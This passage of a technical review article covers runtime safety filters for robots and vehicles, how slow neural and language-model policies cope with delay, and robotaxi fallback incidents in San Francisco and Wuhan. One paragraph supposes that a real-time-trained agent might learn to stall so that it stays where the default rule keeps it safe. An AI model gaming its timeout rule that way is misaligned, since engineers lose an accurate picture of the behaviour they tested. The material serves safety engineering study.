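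A module that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, so a second theorem gives conditions under which the main controller always stays in control. Each of its commands must leave some permanently safe sequence available, the backup controller must always find such a sequence, and the module must accept it.

In one simulation, 15 F-16s started on a circle and had to cross to the other side. When neural networks controlled the aircraft directly, two planes collided. With the decision module, all 15 crossed and stayed 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembled traffic on a roundabout.

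Unlike in predictive control, the commands can come from any source, but the decision module needs an accurate model of the machine and enough computing power to finish most of its checks. If the module regularly runs out of time, the machine stays safe but often has to pull over.

### Returning control

A late computation is often a temporary problem, so the machine should be able to resume its task. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup in the classical Simplex design stays in control permanently once it takes over. This is defensible if the main controller is faulty, since it would probably repeat the mistake. But it would prevent a delivery robot from making any more deliveries after a single missed deadline.

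If the backup returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the machine may switch controllers repeatedly near the boundary, which wears out its motors and makes the ride unpleasant. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish such designs from *latched* ones, in which the backup keeps control until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Other latched systems wait for a person to reset them.

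Neural Simplex uses one of two conditions for returning control to the neural network. It can simulate the network for a number of steps and switch back if the backup would not have to take over again in that time, or it can wait until the machine is far enough from the boundary of the recoverable set. A poor choice reduces performance but doesn't make the machine unsafe, because the decision module continues to check every command.

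While the backup is in control, Neural Simplex also retrains the neural network. The network keeps proposing commands, which the software simulates without running them on the machine, and the software penalizes the network for each command that would have required the backup. Phan and colleagues tested this kind of penalty on a simulated pendulum by training some networks with penalties and others on the backup's corrections. In 1,000 test runs, the networks trained on corrections proposed an unrecoverable command every time, while those trained with penalties never did. The networks trained only on corrections presumably never learned that their own proposals were bad. A filter that corrects a controller during training without signaling the error may therefore leave the controller dependent on the filter.

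Synergistic Simplex tries to avoid switching away from the main controller. If a command would violate safety limits, the safety layer reports those limits to the main controller and requests a new command. It overrides the main controller only if the new command is also unsafe. The second attempt makes unnecessary stops less likely but takes extra computing time, so it helps less when the main controller is already late.

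### When the backup is a poor judge of safety

The main criticism of these filters is that they evaluate the nominal policy by whether the backup would work, not by whether the nominal policy itself is safe. Kim and colleagues call this "safety evaluation on backup". In one of their simulations, a car drives along a clear motorway lane. Its backup policy is to move to an empty lane further to the side, but another vehicle is in the lane between. The car could drive straight on, but shielding and the backup barrier function both made it change lanes to keep the backup policy feasible.

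One approach is to allow the switch to the backup controller to happen later. Gatekeeper calculated that the car could continue for 6 seconds and that the lane change would be possible again by then, so it did not intervene. Kim and colleagues also simulated a robot in a narrow corridor with an alcove where it could hide. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed.

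| Filter | Nominal policy in control, motorway | Nominal policy in control, corridor | Robot got through the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 60.8% | 28.8% | No |
| Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | 55.3% | No |
| Gatekeeper | 100% | 87.5% | Yes |

The robot kept retreating to the alcove with the first two filters, but with gatekeeper it hid once and then went on to its goal. The results are averages over only five runs per scenario, and one of the reviewers, Dimitra Panagou, helped to develop gatekeeper. Gatekeeper is certain, however, to accept every state that shielding accepts, because the switching time that shielding tests is among those gatekeeper tests. Its advantage disappears if the longest switching time it tests is too short.

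Switching later is risky for an agent that may run out of thinking time. Gatekeeper checks that the backup will work at the planned switching time, not at every moment before it. On the motorway, the car may be unable to change lanes safely for several seconds. If its main controller stops producing commands during that time, the car can't use the backup yet. The machine must therefore be able to complete the approved motion without further computation, for example by storing it as a trajectory. Shielding approves at most one control period at a time, and only if a backup will be usable at the end of it.

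Another approach is to prepare several fallbacks. A robot that meets someone in a corridor may be unable to stop in time but still able to reverse or swerve. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) simulate a library of policies in parallel and discard those that would violate a limit. From the rest, they choose the policy that leaves the widest range of commands open, then correct the nominal command as little as possible. They tested this on a wheeled robot among pedestrians, on a drone among virtual obstacles, and in simulations that included a car on a road that suddenly became slippery.

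The policies in the library only have to be safe for a limited time, so designers can add new ones without proving that they lead to a terminal set. This makes the guarantee weaker because a policy, like a plan without a safe ending, can pass the test and still lead to a state from which there is no escape. The guarantee extends beyond that time only if the library consists of true backup policies and meets other conditions. If every policy fails the test, the software issues an emergency command.

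Jäger and colleagues keep the stronger guarantee by using several verified backup controllers. They calculate in advance the states from which each controller succeeds under different conditions, so the decision module only has to look up and combine the results. On their path-following robot, this took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, less than a tenth of the control period. Aircraft designers have also used several manoeuvres, and Hobbs and colleagues mention a system that considers nine to avoid collisions between aircraft. A common approach is to wait until only one manoeuvre still works and then carry it out.

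### Safe commands that make the mission impossible

A monitor can also intervene too rarely. A self-driving car that takes a long detour may never come near a collision but still run out of fuel before it arrives. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that checks for such problems as well as for collisions. It predicts where a command would lead and rejects the command if the car could then no longer visit all required checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal within the remaining budget. Protecting the budget in this way is not in itself an instrumental drive, because the monitor does so only as far as the mission needs.

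Tsai and Hariri tested the monitor in a driving simulator by inserting faulty commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint. They ran each method 108 times.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Fault detection rate | Average interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, collisions only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Mission rules, predicted states | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

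The Simplex monitor detected none of these faults, which is unsurprising because it had no information about the mission. The monitor in the third row detected many of them and intervened far more often than the others, but it did not complete more missions because it often intervened too late to recover. A mission can pass a point of no return, as a braking car can, so the monitor has to predict that point before the mission reaches it.

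Even the best monitor left more than a quarter of the missions incomplete. Its fallback was to stay in lane and slow down, which protects the car but does not bring it closer to a missed checkpoint. If delays count against the mission's budget, every intervention also uses up some of what remains.

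## Learned policies that are slower than the world

Engineers build backup controllers for rare failures of the main controller, but a large neural network is routinely late. Some robots need a new command every 20 milliseconds, while the models that control them can take 100 milliseconds or more to produce one. If such a model produces one command at a time, the backup controls the robot most of the time.

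### A world that waits

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state. The agent's *policy* gives its probability of choosing each action in a given state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

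In this model, nothing happens between the agent receiving a state and acting on it, so a policy that needs a minute for each action can earn as much reward as one that needs a millisecond. Standard training software works the same way. The environment waits while the agent chooses an action, and if the agent updates its network after each step, the environment waits for that too.

A moving world needs a rule for the steps in which the agent has no action ready. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, add this rule to the Markov decision process and call it the *default policy*, β. It might do nothing or repeat the last action, and it may use actions that the agent itself can't choose. They call the result an asynchronous decision process. While β is in control, the state changes with the probabilities

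pᵝ(s′|s) = Σ p(s′|s, a) β(a|s)

where the sum runs over the default actions. The agent's own choices don't appear in this formula. For the agent, then, β is simply part of how the world behaves. If β repeats the last action, that action has to count as part of the state, as it does in the stability analysis of held commands.

The agent can't improve β, no matter how badly β performs. It can only leave β in control less often or avoid the states where β does harm.

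### Regret from learning, inaction and delay

*Regret* is the reward an agent loses in comparison with the best possible policy acting at every step. Riemer and colleagues prove that regret in a moving world is the sum of three parts:

- The regret from learning is the cost of exploring and making mistakes, which arises even in a world that waits. In the worst case, it grows at least with the square root of the number of decisions, so a good learning algorithm can make its share of each decision shrink towards zero.
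- The regret from inaction is the cost of the steps that β controls.
- The regret from delay is the cost of acting on an old observation.

Let m be the length of one step of the environment, i the average interval between two of the agent's own actions, and T the total time. In the worst case, where β is always a poor choice, the regret from inaction is proportional to

(T/i) × (i − m)/m

The first factor is the number of decisions and the second is the number of steps that β controls between them.

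For the delay, let k be the number of steps that pass during one inference (one run of the policy network), and let q measure how predictable the environment is. Every action in every state has a most likely outcome, and q is the probability of that outcome in the least predictable case. In the worst case, the regret from delay is then at least proportional to

(T/i) × (1 − qᵏ)

An agent can in principle foresee the state in which its action will take effect if every step until then takes its most likely course. If the most likely outcome of each step has a probability of at least q, the chance of this happening over a delay of k steps can be as low as qᵏ. In a fully predictable environment, q is 1 and the delay does no harm. The bound can overstate the harm in other environments, because unpredictable events matter only if they affect the reward. Passing clouds, for example, make a camera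 image hard to predict but don't change where a robot should put its feet.

Suppose a game runs at 60 steps per second and inference takes 100 milliseconds, or six steps. If the agent starts each inference only after acting on the last one, it supplies an action on one step in six, and β controls the other five. However well the agent learns to play, β still controls 50 steps in every second.

The agent could instead run six copies of its network, each starting one step after the previous one. An action is then ready at every step, so β is never in control. But each action still comes from an observation six steps old, so if q is 0.95, the delay term is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 0.26 per decision, with either arrangement.

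| | One inference process | Six staggered processes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions per second | 10 | 60 |
| Steps per second under β | 50 | 0 |
| Age of the observation behind each action | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Delay term per decision | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Delay term per second | 2.6 | 15.9 |

The delay term per second rises because the agent makes six times as many decisions, all of them on old information. The formulas leave out constant factors, so adding the rows doesn't give a true total. If a step under β and a unit of the delay term counted about equally, staggering would reduce the total from about 53 to 16. It would help less in a less predictable game. With q at 0.5, for example, the delay term is 0.98 per decision.

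### Staggered inference in games

The six processes must start at different times, or their actions would arrive together and overwrite one another. Riemer and colleagues give two ways to stagger them. In the first, every process waits until the longest inference time seen so far has passed before it acts, which keeps the actions evenly spaced. The second spaces the processes by the average inference time, which needs fewer processes but makes the intervals between actions irregular and the resulting problem harder to learn.

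They tested the first method in a simulated Game Boy that ran at its normal speed of about 60 frames per second. The default policy was to press no button. In *Pokémon Blue*, the player decides when to move on, so pressing nothing only delays progress. An agent with 100 million parameters that used staggered inference and separate learning processes progressed through a series of battles faster than an agent that did everything in sequence.

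Pressing nothing, the default action, was almost harmless in the other game but ruinous in *Tetris*, where pieces keep falling. Agents that ran inference in sequence did no better than random play once they had a million parameters or more. Staggered agents scored much higher, even with around a billion parameters.

Results on three Atari games fit the delay formula. Even large, slow networks beat the human reference score in *Krull*, which is predictable. In *Boxing*, the opponent moves at random, and the agents struggled to stay at human level once their actions came late.

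The number of processes needed grew in proportion to the inference time. Each process in these experiments had its own processor core, and the largest models needed more than one machine. Several copies of a model on one graphics processor would compete for memory, and the paper leaves that problem open.

A network can also run its layers in parallel. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Anokin, Rishav and colleagues, 2025) has each layer start on the next observation as soon as it has passed on its result for the previous one. This made inference between 6% and 350% faster on standard hardware. An observation still has to pass through every layer, so with six layers that take one step each, the action is again based on an observation six steps old.

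Anokin and colleagues therefore add connections that skip layers. The final layer receives the newest observation almost directly, along with older observations that more layers have processed. In a maze, for instance, the slow path could work out the route while the fast path keeps track of where the agent is. The delay counts as one step instead of six in the worst-case bound, which lowers the term from 0.26 to 0.05 when q is 0.95.

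The gain is smaller in practice because a single layer can't extract much from the newest observation. Still, when each layer was fast, these agents performed about as well as one with instantaneous inference in many of the test environments, which included simulated walking robots and simple arcade games. When a layer takes longer than an environment step, β repeats the last action.

### Action chunks

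Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives typical figures for their speed. The 3-billion-parameter model π0 is meant to supply a command every 20 milliseconds, but on a fast consumer graphics card it takes 46 milliseconds to process its input, before it generates any commands. A 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had optimised for speed still took 321 milliseconds.

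These models make up for their slowness by producing an action chunk in each inference. A chunk might contain 50 commands, enough for one second. The robot usually carries out only the first part, perhaps 25 commands, before it switches to a newer chunk. Following each chunk for longer makes the robot slower to react to changes, but switching more often can make its movements jerky, because successive chunks may follow different strategies.

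While an inference runs, the rest of the old chunk can serve as β. It is the stored tail of an old plan, like the unused commands in predictive control, but unlike them, it isn't required to end in a state where the robot can safely stay.

### Pausing, overlapping and real-time chunking

The simplest arrangement is for the robot to finish its 25 commands, send a new camera image to the model and wait. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) says the robot idles or repeats its last command at the end of every chunk. Black and colleagues found that a newer model, π0.5, took 76 milliseconds to run. With the delay of a local network added, the robot moves for half a second and then stops for roughly a tenth of a second.

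Pausing wastes time and puts the robot in situations its training didn't cover, because these models learn by imitating people, who don't pause twice a second. Pausing is also possible only for a robot whose commands are positions, since it can hold the last one. A robot controlled by forces has no single command that keeps it still in every situation.

The robot can avoid the pause by starting the next inference early and following the old chunk in the meantime. But if it switches as soon as the new chunk is ready, the two chunks may require incompatible movements. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old chunk takes an arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it under. By the time the new chunk arrives, the arm is already moving up, and switching would jerk it downwards. Averaging the two chunks makes the change smoother but could steer the arm into the obstacle. *VLASH* (2025)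 traces such unstable movements to what Schneider and colleagues call the stale-state problem.

Black and colleagues propose a method called *real-time chunking*. If inference takes four steps, the robot will carry out the next four commands of the old chunk before the new one is ready. The method keeps these four as the start of the new chunk and generates the rest to fit them, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph.

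Their illustration has a chunk of 16 commands:

| Commands in the new chunk | Relation to the old chunk |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Frozen, because the robot carries them out during inference |
| 5 to 11 | The old chunk has commands for these steps, and they influence the new ones less and less |
| 12 to 16 | New, because they lie beyond the end of the old chunk |

The model generates a chunk by refining random numbers in several rounds. In each round, real-time chunking adds a correction that pulls the new commands towards the old ones. The pull is at full strength for the frozen commands, weakens over the middle group and is zero for the last group. If only the frozen commands are corrected, the new chunk can still switch strategy just after them. The corrections lengthened inference from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

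Before inference starts, the method has to predict how long it will take, and it uses the longest of several recent delays as its estimate. *World Action Models in Real Time* warns that if inference takes longer than predicted, the controller can enter the new chunk at a point that doesn't match the robot's position, making the robot jump.

Black and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot in six tasks, including folding a shirt, plugging in a network cable, and striking a match to light a candle. They ran 480 episodes, totaling 28 hours of robot time, and added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay in some of them. They measured the share of each task that the robot completed per unit of time.

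- With real-time chunking, the added delay made no difference.
- With pauses, performance fell steadily as the delay grew.
- With overlapping chunks and averaging, the robot couldn't run at all under added delay, because it shook so strongly that its protective stop cut in.

Real-time chunking was faster than pausing even after Black and colleagues subtracted the time spent paused. The robot made fewer mistakes and retried less, which supports the idea that pauses disturb a policy trained without them. The advantage was clear in the match task, where the robot had only one attempt. The three researchers work at Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5. They ran only ten trials for each combination of task, method and delay. In simulation, where they ran 2,048 trials for each data point, real-time chunking again handled delay best.

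### Training with the delay

The correction during inference partly defeats its own purpose, because it adds to the delay it is supposed to hide. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) move the work into training. They choose a random delay for each training example, give the model that number of correct commands as a fixed beginning, and train it only on the rest. The model learns to continue from the commands the robot has already committed to, so no correction is needed during inference.

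In simulation, the new method worked better than the original when inference took two steps or more, and very slightly worse at shorter delays. On a real robot that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, both methods had similar success rates and were faster than pausing. The total delay averaged 108 milliseconds with the new method and 135 with the original. The designer now has to guess the range of delays in advance, which in the robot experiments was zero to ten steps, or up to 200 milliseconds.

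Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, also train with random delays, but for a different reason. Even if two chunks join smoothly, the commands that the robot carries out during inference come from an older observation than the rest of the new chunk. The model learned to continue from its own earlier commands, but the robot never carries those out. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore train the model to produce good later commands when the earlier ones come from another source.

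Smooth movement is not the same as quick reaction. If a ball rolls towards the robot just after an inference has started, the model won't see it until the next one. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, calculate the average time between such an event and the robot's response. If C is the inference time and E is the time for which the robot follows each chunk, the average is

1.5C + 0.5E with pauses, and C + 0.5E with overlap

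With C at 100 milliseconds and E at 500, overlapping only shortens the average reaction time from 400 to 350 milliseconds. Starting a new inference as soon as the last one ends would reduce E to 100 and the average to 150. Lu and colleagues also have the model finish the first command in a chunk after one round of refinement instead of ten, and send it to the robot while working on the others. The model still has to process the camera images first, so the reaction time falls by less than a factor of ten.

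Delay causes another problem when a robot continues reinforcement learning after its initial training. Suppose the camera shows a cup 10 centimetres from the gripper. The new commands start 7 centimetres from the cup if the old chunk moves the gripper 3 centimetres closer during inference, but 10 centimetres away if the old chunk keeps the gripper still. The same observation and new commands then have different results, and nothing in the learning algorithm's input accounts for the difference, so the agent's observations no longer satisfy the Markov assumption.

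In *Learning to Act While Waiting*, Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026) restore it approximately by also giving the learner a newer observation and the list of old commands that the robot will carry out during inference. π0 spends about the first two thirds of its inference time interpreting images and language, and the last third generating commands. Zhu and colleagues leave this large model unchanged and train a small second network to choose the random numbers from which generation starts. This network runs just before the last third, so it can use a camera image from that moment.

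On three tasks with a real two-armed robot, this method improved the policy through practice. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on these tasks, whether the robot paused during inference or kept moving. Anokin and colleagues had also found that their networks needed a record of recent actions. In both methods, the agent has to know which actions were carried out while it was computing.

### When the queue runs empty

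Overlapping only works if the next chunk arrives before the robot has used up the current one. A slow network connection or a busy server can prevent this. *SmolVLA* (2025) describes a robot that requests a new chunk as soon as the share of commands left in its queue falls below a threshold, such as 70%. With a threshold of zero, it would request a chunk only when the queue was empty, and would wait idle until the chunk arrived.

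A fallback outside the model then determines what the robot does. *Pixel* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled, two-armed robot of the same name, whose software keeps a hold target until a new chunk arrives. Its targets are poses for the hands and head, and a separate controller keeps moving the joints towards them, so the robot comes to rest. Holding a pose is much safer than holding an acceleration or a motor force, but it doesn't help if the robot is in someone's way or has to catch a moving object.

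In *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving*, Bansal, He and colleagues (2026) connected ten robot arms to one graphics processor. Some sorted stationary toy bricks, and others picked bricks off a moving turntable. The turntable robots could follow each chunk of actions for only a third of a second before it was out of date, half as long as the others. Empty queues, which the paper calls "starvation", did more harm to the turntable robots' work.

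The processor can't serve all ten robots at once without slowing down, so the server has to decide whose queue may run empty. A common rule is to serve the robots that will run out soonest. Bansal and colleagues instead simulate how each choice would affect all the queues, and give some robots more weight. With one turntable robot and nine others, this nearly doubled the number of bricks the turntable robot sorted, and the others lost nothing. When half of the robots worked at turntables, those robots gained, but the rest did worse as a result.

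A robot can sometimes skip inference. *Reflex* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stores chunks from earlier successful attempts and combines those that suited similar situations. On a small real arm, the store supplied 79.3% of the chunks, and decisions were about three times as fast. Small errors can build up until the arm gets stuck, so the software runs the full model at intervals and whenever progress falls behind that of past successes. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a system deliberates by default and falls back on a quick stored answer.

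### Teaching a language model to reason on time

Language models that reason before acting face much longer delays, and their default policy is often a single fixed action. Wen and colleagues provided an early test in November 2025 with their Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which contains the games Freeway, Snake and Overcooked. They also built AgileThinker, an agent that runs two models at once: one reasons at length, while the other reads the unfinished reasoning and chooses a move before each deadline. Under time pressure, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58, while the planning agent's fell to 0.05. Cutting off a reasoning model at the deadline worked badly because the truncated output seldom contained a usable move.

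AgileThinker's designer decides in advance how it divides its time. Schneider and colleagues wanted the model to learn when to stop reasoning. In their version of Frogger, where a frog must cross a busy road, a late answer becomes a null action, so the frog stays still while the cars move. Their training method has three parts.

1. The model practises in an environment that doesn't wait, so its training includes null actions and their consequences.
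2. Each new state of the game enters the model's context as soon as it occurs, even in the middle of its reasoning. The model can then change its mind if a car has moved.
3. The time limit starts at a generous 1,600 tokens per step and gets shorter every 40 rounds of training. To reach 50 tokens after 640 rounds, it shrinks by about a fifth each time.

When the limit dropped from 400 tokens to 50, the model trained in a world that waits lost at least 97% of its reward. The model trained with all three parts lost 18% on the tasks it had practised and 31% on an unseen one. A simpler method, which forces the model to answer when it reaches the limit, lost 43% and 54% respectively.

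The models also failed in different ways. The table shows how games with 50 tokens per step ended on the unseen Frogger task, in which the frog has to cross the road and come back.

| Training | Hit while still reasoning | Failed through a wrong move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a waiting world | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| With forced answers | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Real-time method | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

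The first model never made a wrong move, but it lost every game because of the moves β made while in control. The second never left β in control, but its own moves were poor as a result. The third ran some risk of both leaving β in control and making poor moves.

Schneider and colleagues added the three parts one at a time in Snake. With 50 tokens per step on practised tasks, the model scored 0.02 (out of 1) after training in a world that waited for it. Training in real time raised the score to 0.55, adding the updates during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and adding the gradual tightening raised it to 0.85. Most of the improvement therefore came from real-time training, which let the model experience what happens when it is late.

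The experiments used one fairly small model, with 4 billion parameters, in simple games where time is measured in tokens. The gradual tightening also requires control over the speed of the environment, which is possible in a simulator but not in the physical world.

### Behaviour that grows around the default

An agent that trains in real time learns about β the same way it learns about the traffic. Suppose three more steps of reasoning would raise a frog's chance of getting across from 75% to 95%, and β keeps the frog still in the meantime. On the kerb, standing still is safe, so the frog should reason first. In a lane where a car has a 10% chance per step of hitting a motionless frog, the frog's chance of surviving the three steps is 0.9³, or about 73%. Its overall chance of getting across is then about 69%, so it should move at once.

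Suppose instead that β repeats the frog's last move. Reasoning on the kerb would no longer be safe, because the frog could hop into the road before it finishes reasoning. The best policy is therefore different, even though the traffic and the reward are the same. An agent trained under the first rule and then run under the second would still stop to reason on the kerb, where it is no longer safe.

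The error rates that Schneider and colleagues report are consistent with a model that has learned where it can safely take time to reason, but they don't show where the frog was at the time. An agent might also learn to stall to reach or stay in such places. Engineers who replace a timeout rule after training, for instance by changing a held command to a stop, have changed the environment that the policy learned in. They would need to test the policy again, even if the new rule is safer on its own.

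## Stopping, going home and saving power in deployed machines

Most deployed machines have simple fallbacks. A robotaxi stops, a drone flies home, and a spacecraft turns its solar panels to the Sun and waits for commands. Public records rarely show a machine falling back purely because its own computation was late, partly because companies publish little about timing. In most known cases, the machine had found no acceptable answer, a monitor overruled its software or switched it off, or the machine was waiting for a person to reply.

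The closest case on a public road is probably the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed it to delay its response for one second, or until the test driver took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. The car covered about 18 metres in that second. The software kept to its time limit, but the limit was too long for the situation, and the fallback in the meantime was to keep driving. Uber later removed the delay.

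### The minimal risk condition

When a robotaxi can't continue, it falls back to a *minimal risk condition*. The engineering society SAE defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not finish its trip. The definition doesn't specify where the car must stop, and even a live traffic lane qualifies if the car can't get any further. A car in a minimal risk condition therefore isn't always in a safe set.

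California tightened its rules in April 2026. Manufacturers must now describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). They must also describe a second fallback, which brings a driverless car to a controlled stop if its driving system has failed too badly to carry out the first.

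Manufacturers must also report every *immobilization*, in which a driverless car stops in an active lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. They must give the length of the stop and say whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether any of their other cars were stuck at the same time. Previously, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned of such stops only from social media and the news.

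The rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of receiving a notice.

The United Nations (2026) received a draft regulation on automated driving in July 2026 and gave countries six months to object before it counts as adopted. Manufacturers will need audited safety management and will have to monitor how their cars perform in use, according to UN News (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, a page by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that under the UN rules, a car that relies on a person as its fallback must enter a "mitigated risk condition" by itself if the person doesn't respond. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft from April,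 notes that manufacturers would not have to report a car that reached this condition in an unsafe place. California's immobilization reports would cover many such stops.

### When the fallback does the damage

The California Assembly Transportation Committee also recounts an October 2021 crash that began with a false alarm from a monitor. A diagnostic function in a Pony.ai test car mistook a harmless rounding error for a mismatch in the car's position, and the driving system shut down, leaving the moving car without a driver. The car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled three cars.

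On 2 October 2023, a human hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped, but its fallback then made it move again, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet. According to the recall notice that Cruise filed that November, the collision detection software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and ordered the car to pull over out of traffic. Cruise updated the software in 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after such a collision. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash, and Cruise never regained permission to operate cars without a human on board.

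Pulling over is usually better than stopping in a traffic lane, and critics of later standstills have called for it. But to pull over safely, the car needs information about what is around and underneath it, and it may have lost that information during the event that triggered the fallback.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Cars stood at junctions because the human assistants' replies were late, not because the cars' own computers were slow.

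*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), in The Voice of San Francisco, gives figures from a hearing that the city held in March 2026. Just over 800 Waymo robotaxis entered the area affected by the outage, and there were 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. City staff called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

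People had to retrieve robotaxis by hand in at least 63 cases, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The summary also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that number must be a count of stoppages, not of separate vehicles.

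A staff large enough for a normal day can be far too small when every car needs help at once. Suppose each request takes an assistant one minute. With 70 assistants, ten cars that request help at the same time all get an answer within a minute. If 800 cars request help at once, the last one waits more than 11 minutes, and it may need help again at the next dark junction.

Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who did not think the cars' software had failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Software and operations are hard to separate here, because the cars were designed to ask for confirmation. Waymo had introduced these requests as an early precaution, when it had fewer cars, and had not adapted them as its fleet grew. The company can now inform all its cars of a regional power cut, so that they cross dark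 junctions without asking. An unfamiliar event could still make many cars ask at once. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many cars there were for each remote operator.

### Standstills in Wuhan and on 4 July

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. At least 100 were affected, according to a traffic police officer cited by Reuters (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and found no injuries. Some passengers were trapped for up to two hours, according to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026).

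The police blamed a "system failure", and an automated message in one car mentioned a "network issue". Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought the cars had more likely lost contact with the company's central system than had a fault in their driving software. If so, a monitor probably stopped the cars because the connection had failed. Zhu said that they should ideally have pulled over. One passenger's car left the main carriageway after the emergency call system responded, so at least that car could still drive.

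China then stopped issuing permits for new robotaxis, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. Some cities have since resumed issuing them, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*.

On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge caused a huge traffic jam in northern San Francisco. Some Waymo cars were stuck in it for so long that their batteries ran out. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens of these cars and quotes a witness who saw about 20, while *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) reports around a dozen. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that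 clearing them took several hours.

Waymo blamed extreme congestion, so the main trigger was probably that the cars had no acceptable way forward. Unanswered requests for help may have made it worse. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service, and Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a robotaxi without a connection can't get help.

A stationary electric car still uses energy for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If these draw 3 kilowatts, a car with 9 kilowatt-hours left will have a flat battery after three hours and won't be able to move even when the road clears. The car could save energy by switching off most of its equipment, but it might fail to make way for an ambulance. It could also leave for a charger earlier, but that takes it out of service while it still has charge to spare.

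After the event, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state to make Waymo prove that it can keep traffic moving before it deploys its cars in such situations. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo pointed to other large events it had served successfully, such as the Super Bowl. The company promised to learn from 4 July but did not name a specific fix.

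Stopping can also put the passenger in danger. Barmann describes a man who sat in a stationary Waymo for about ten minutes in May while two vandals smashed the windscreen. He could not get customer service to move the car. Activists discovered in 2023 that they could immobilize robotaxis by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet.

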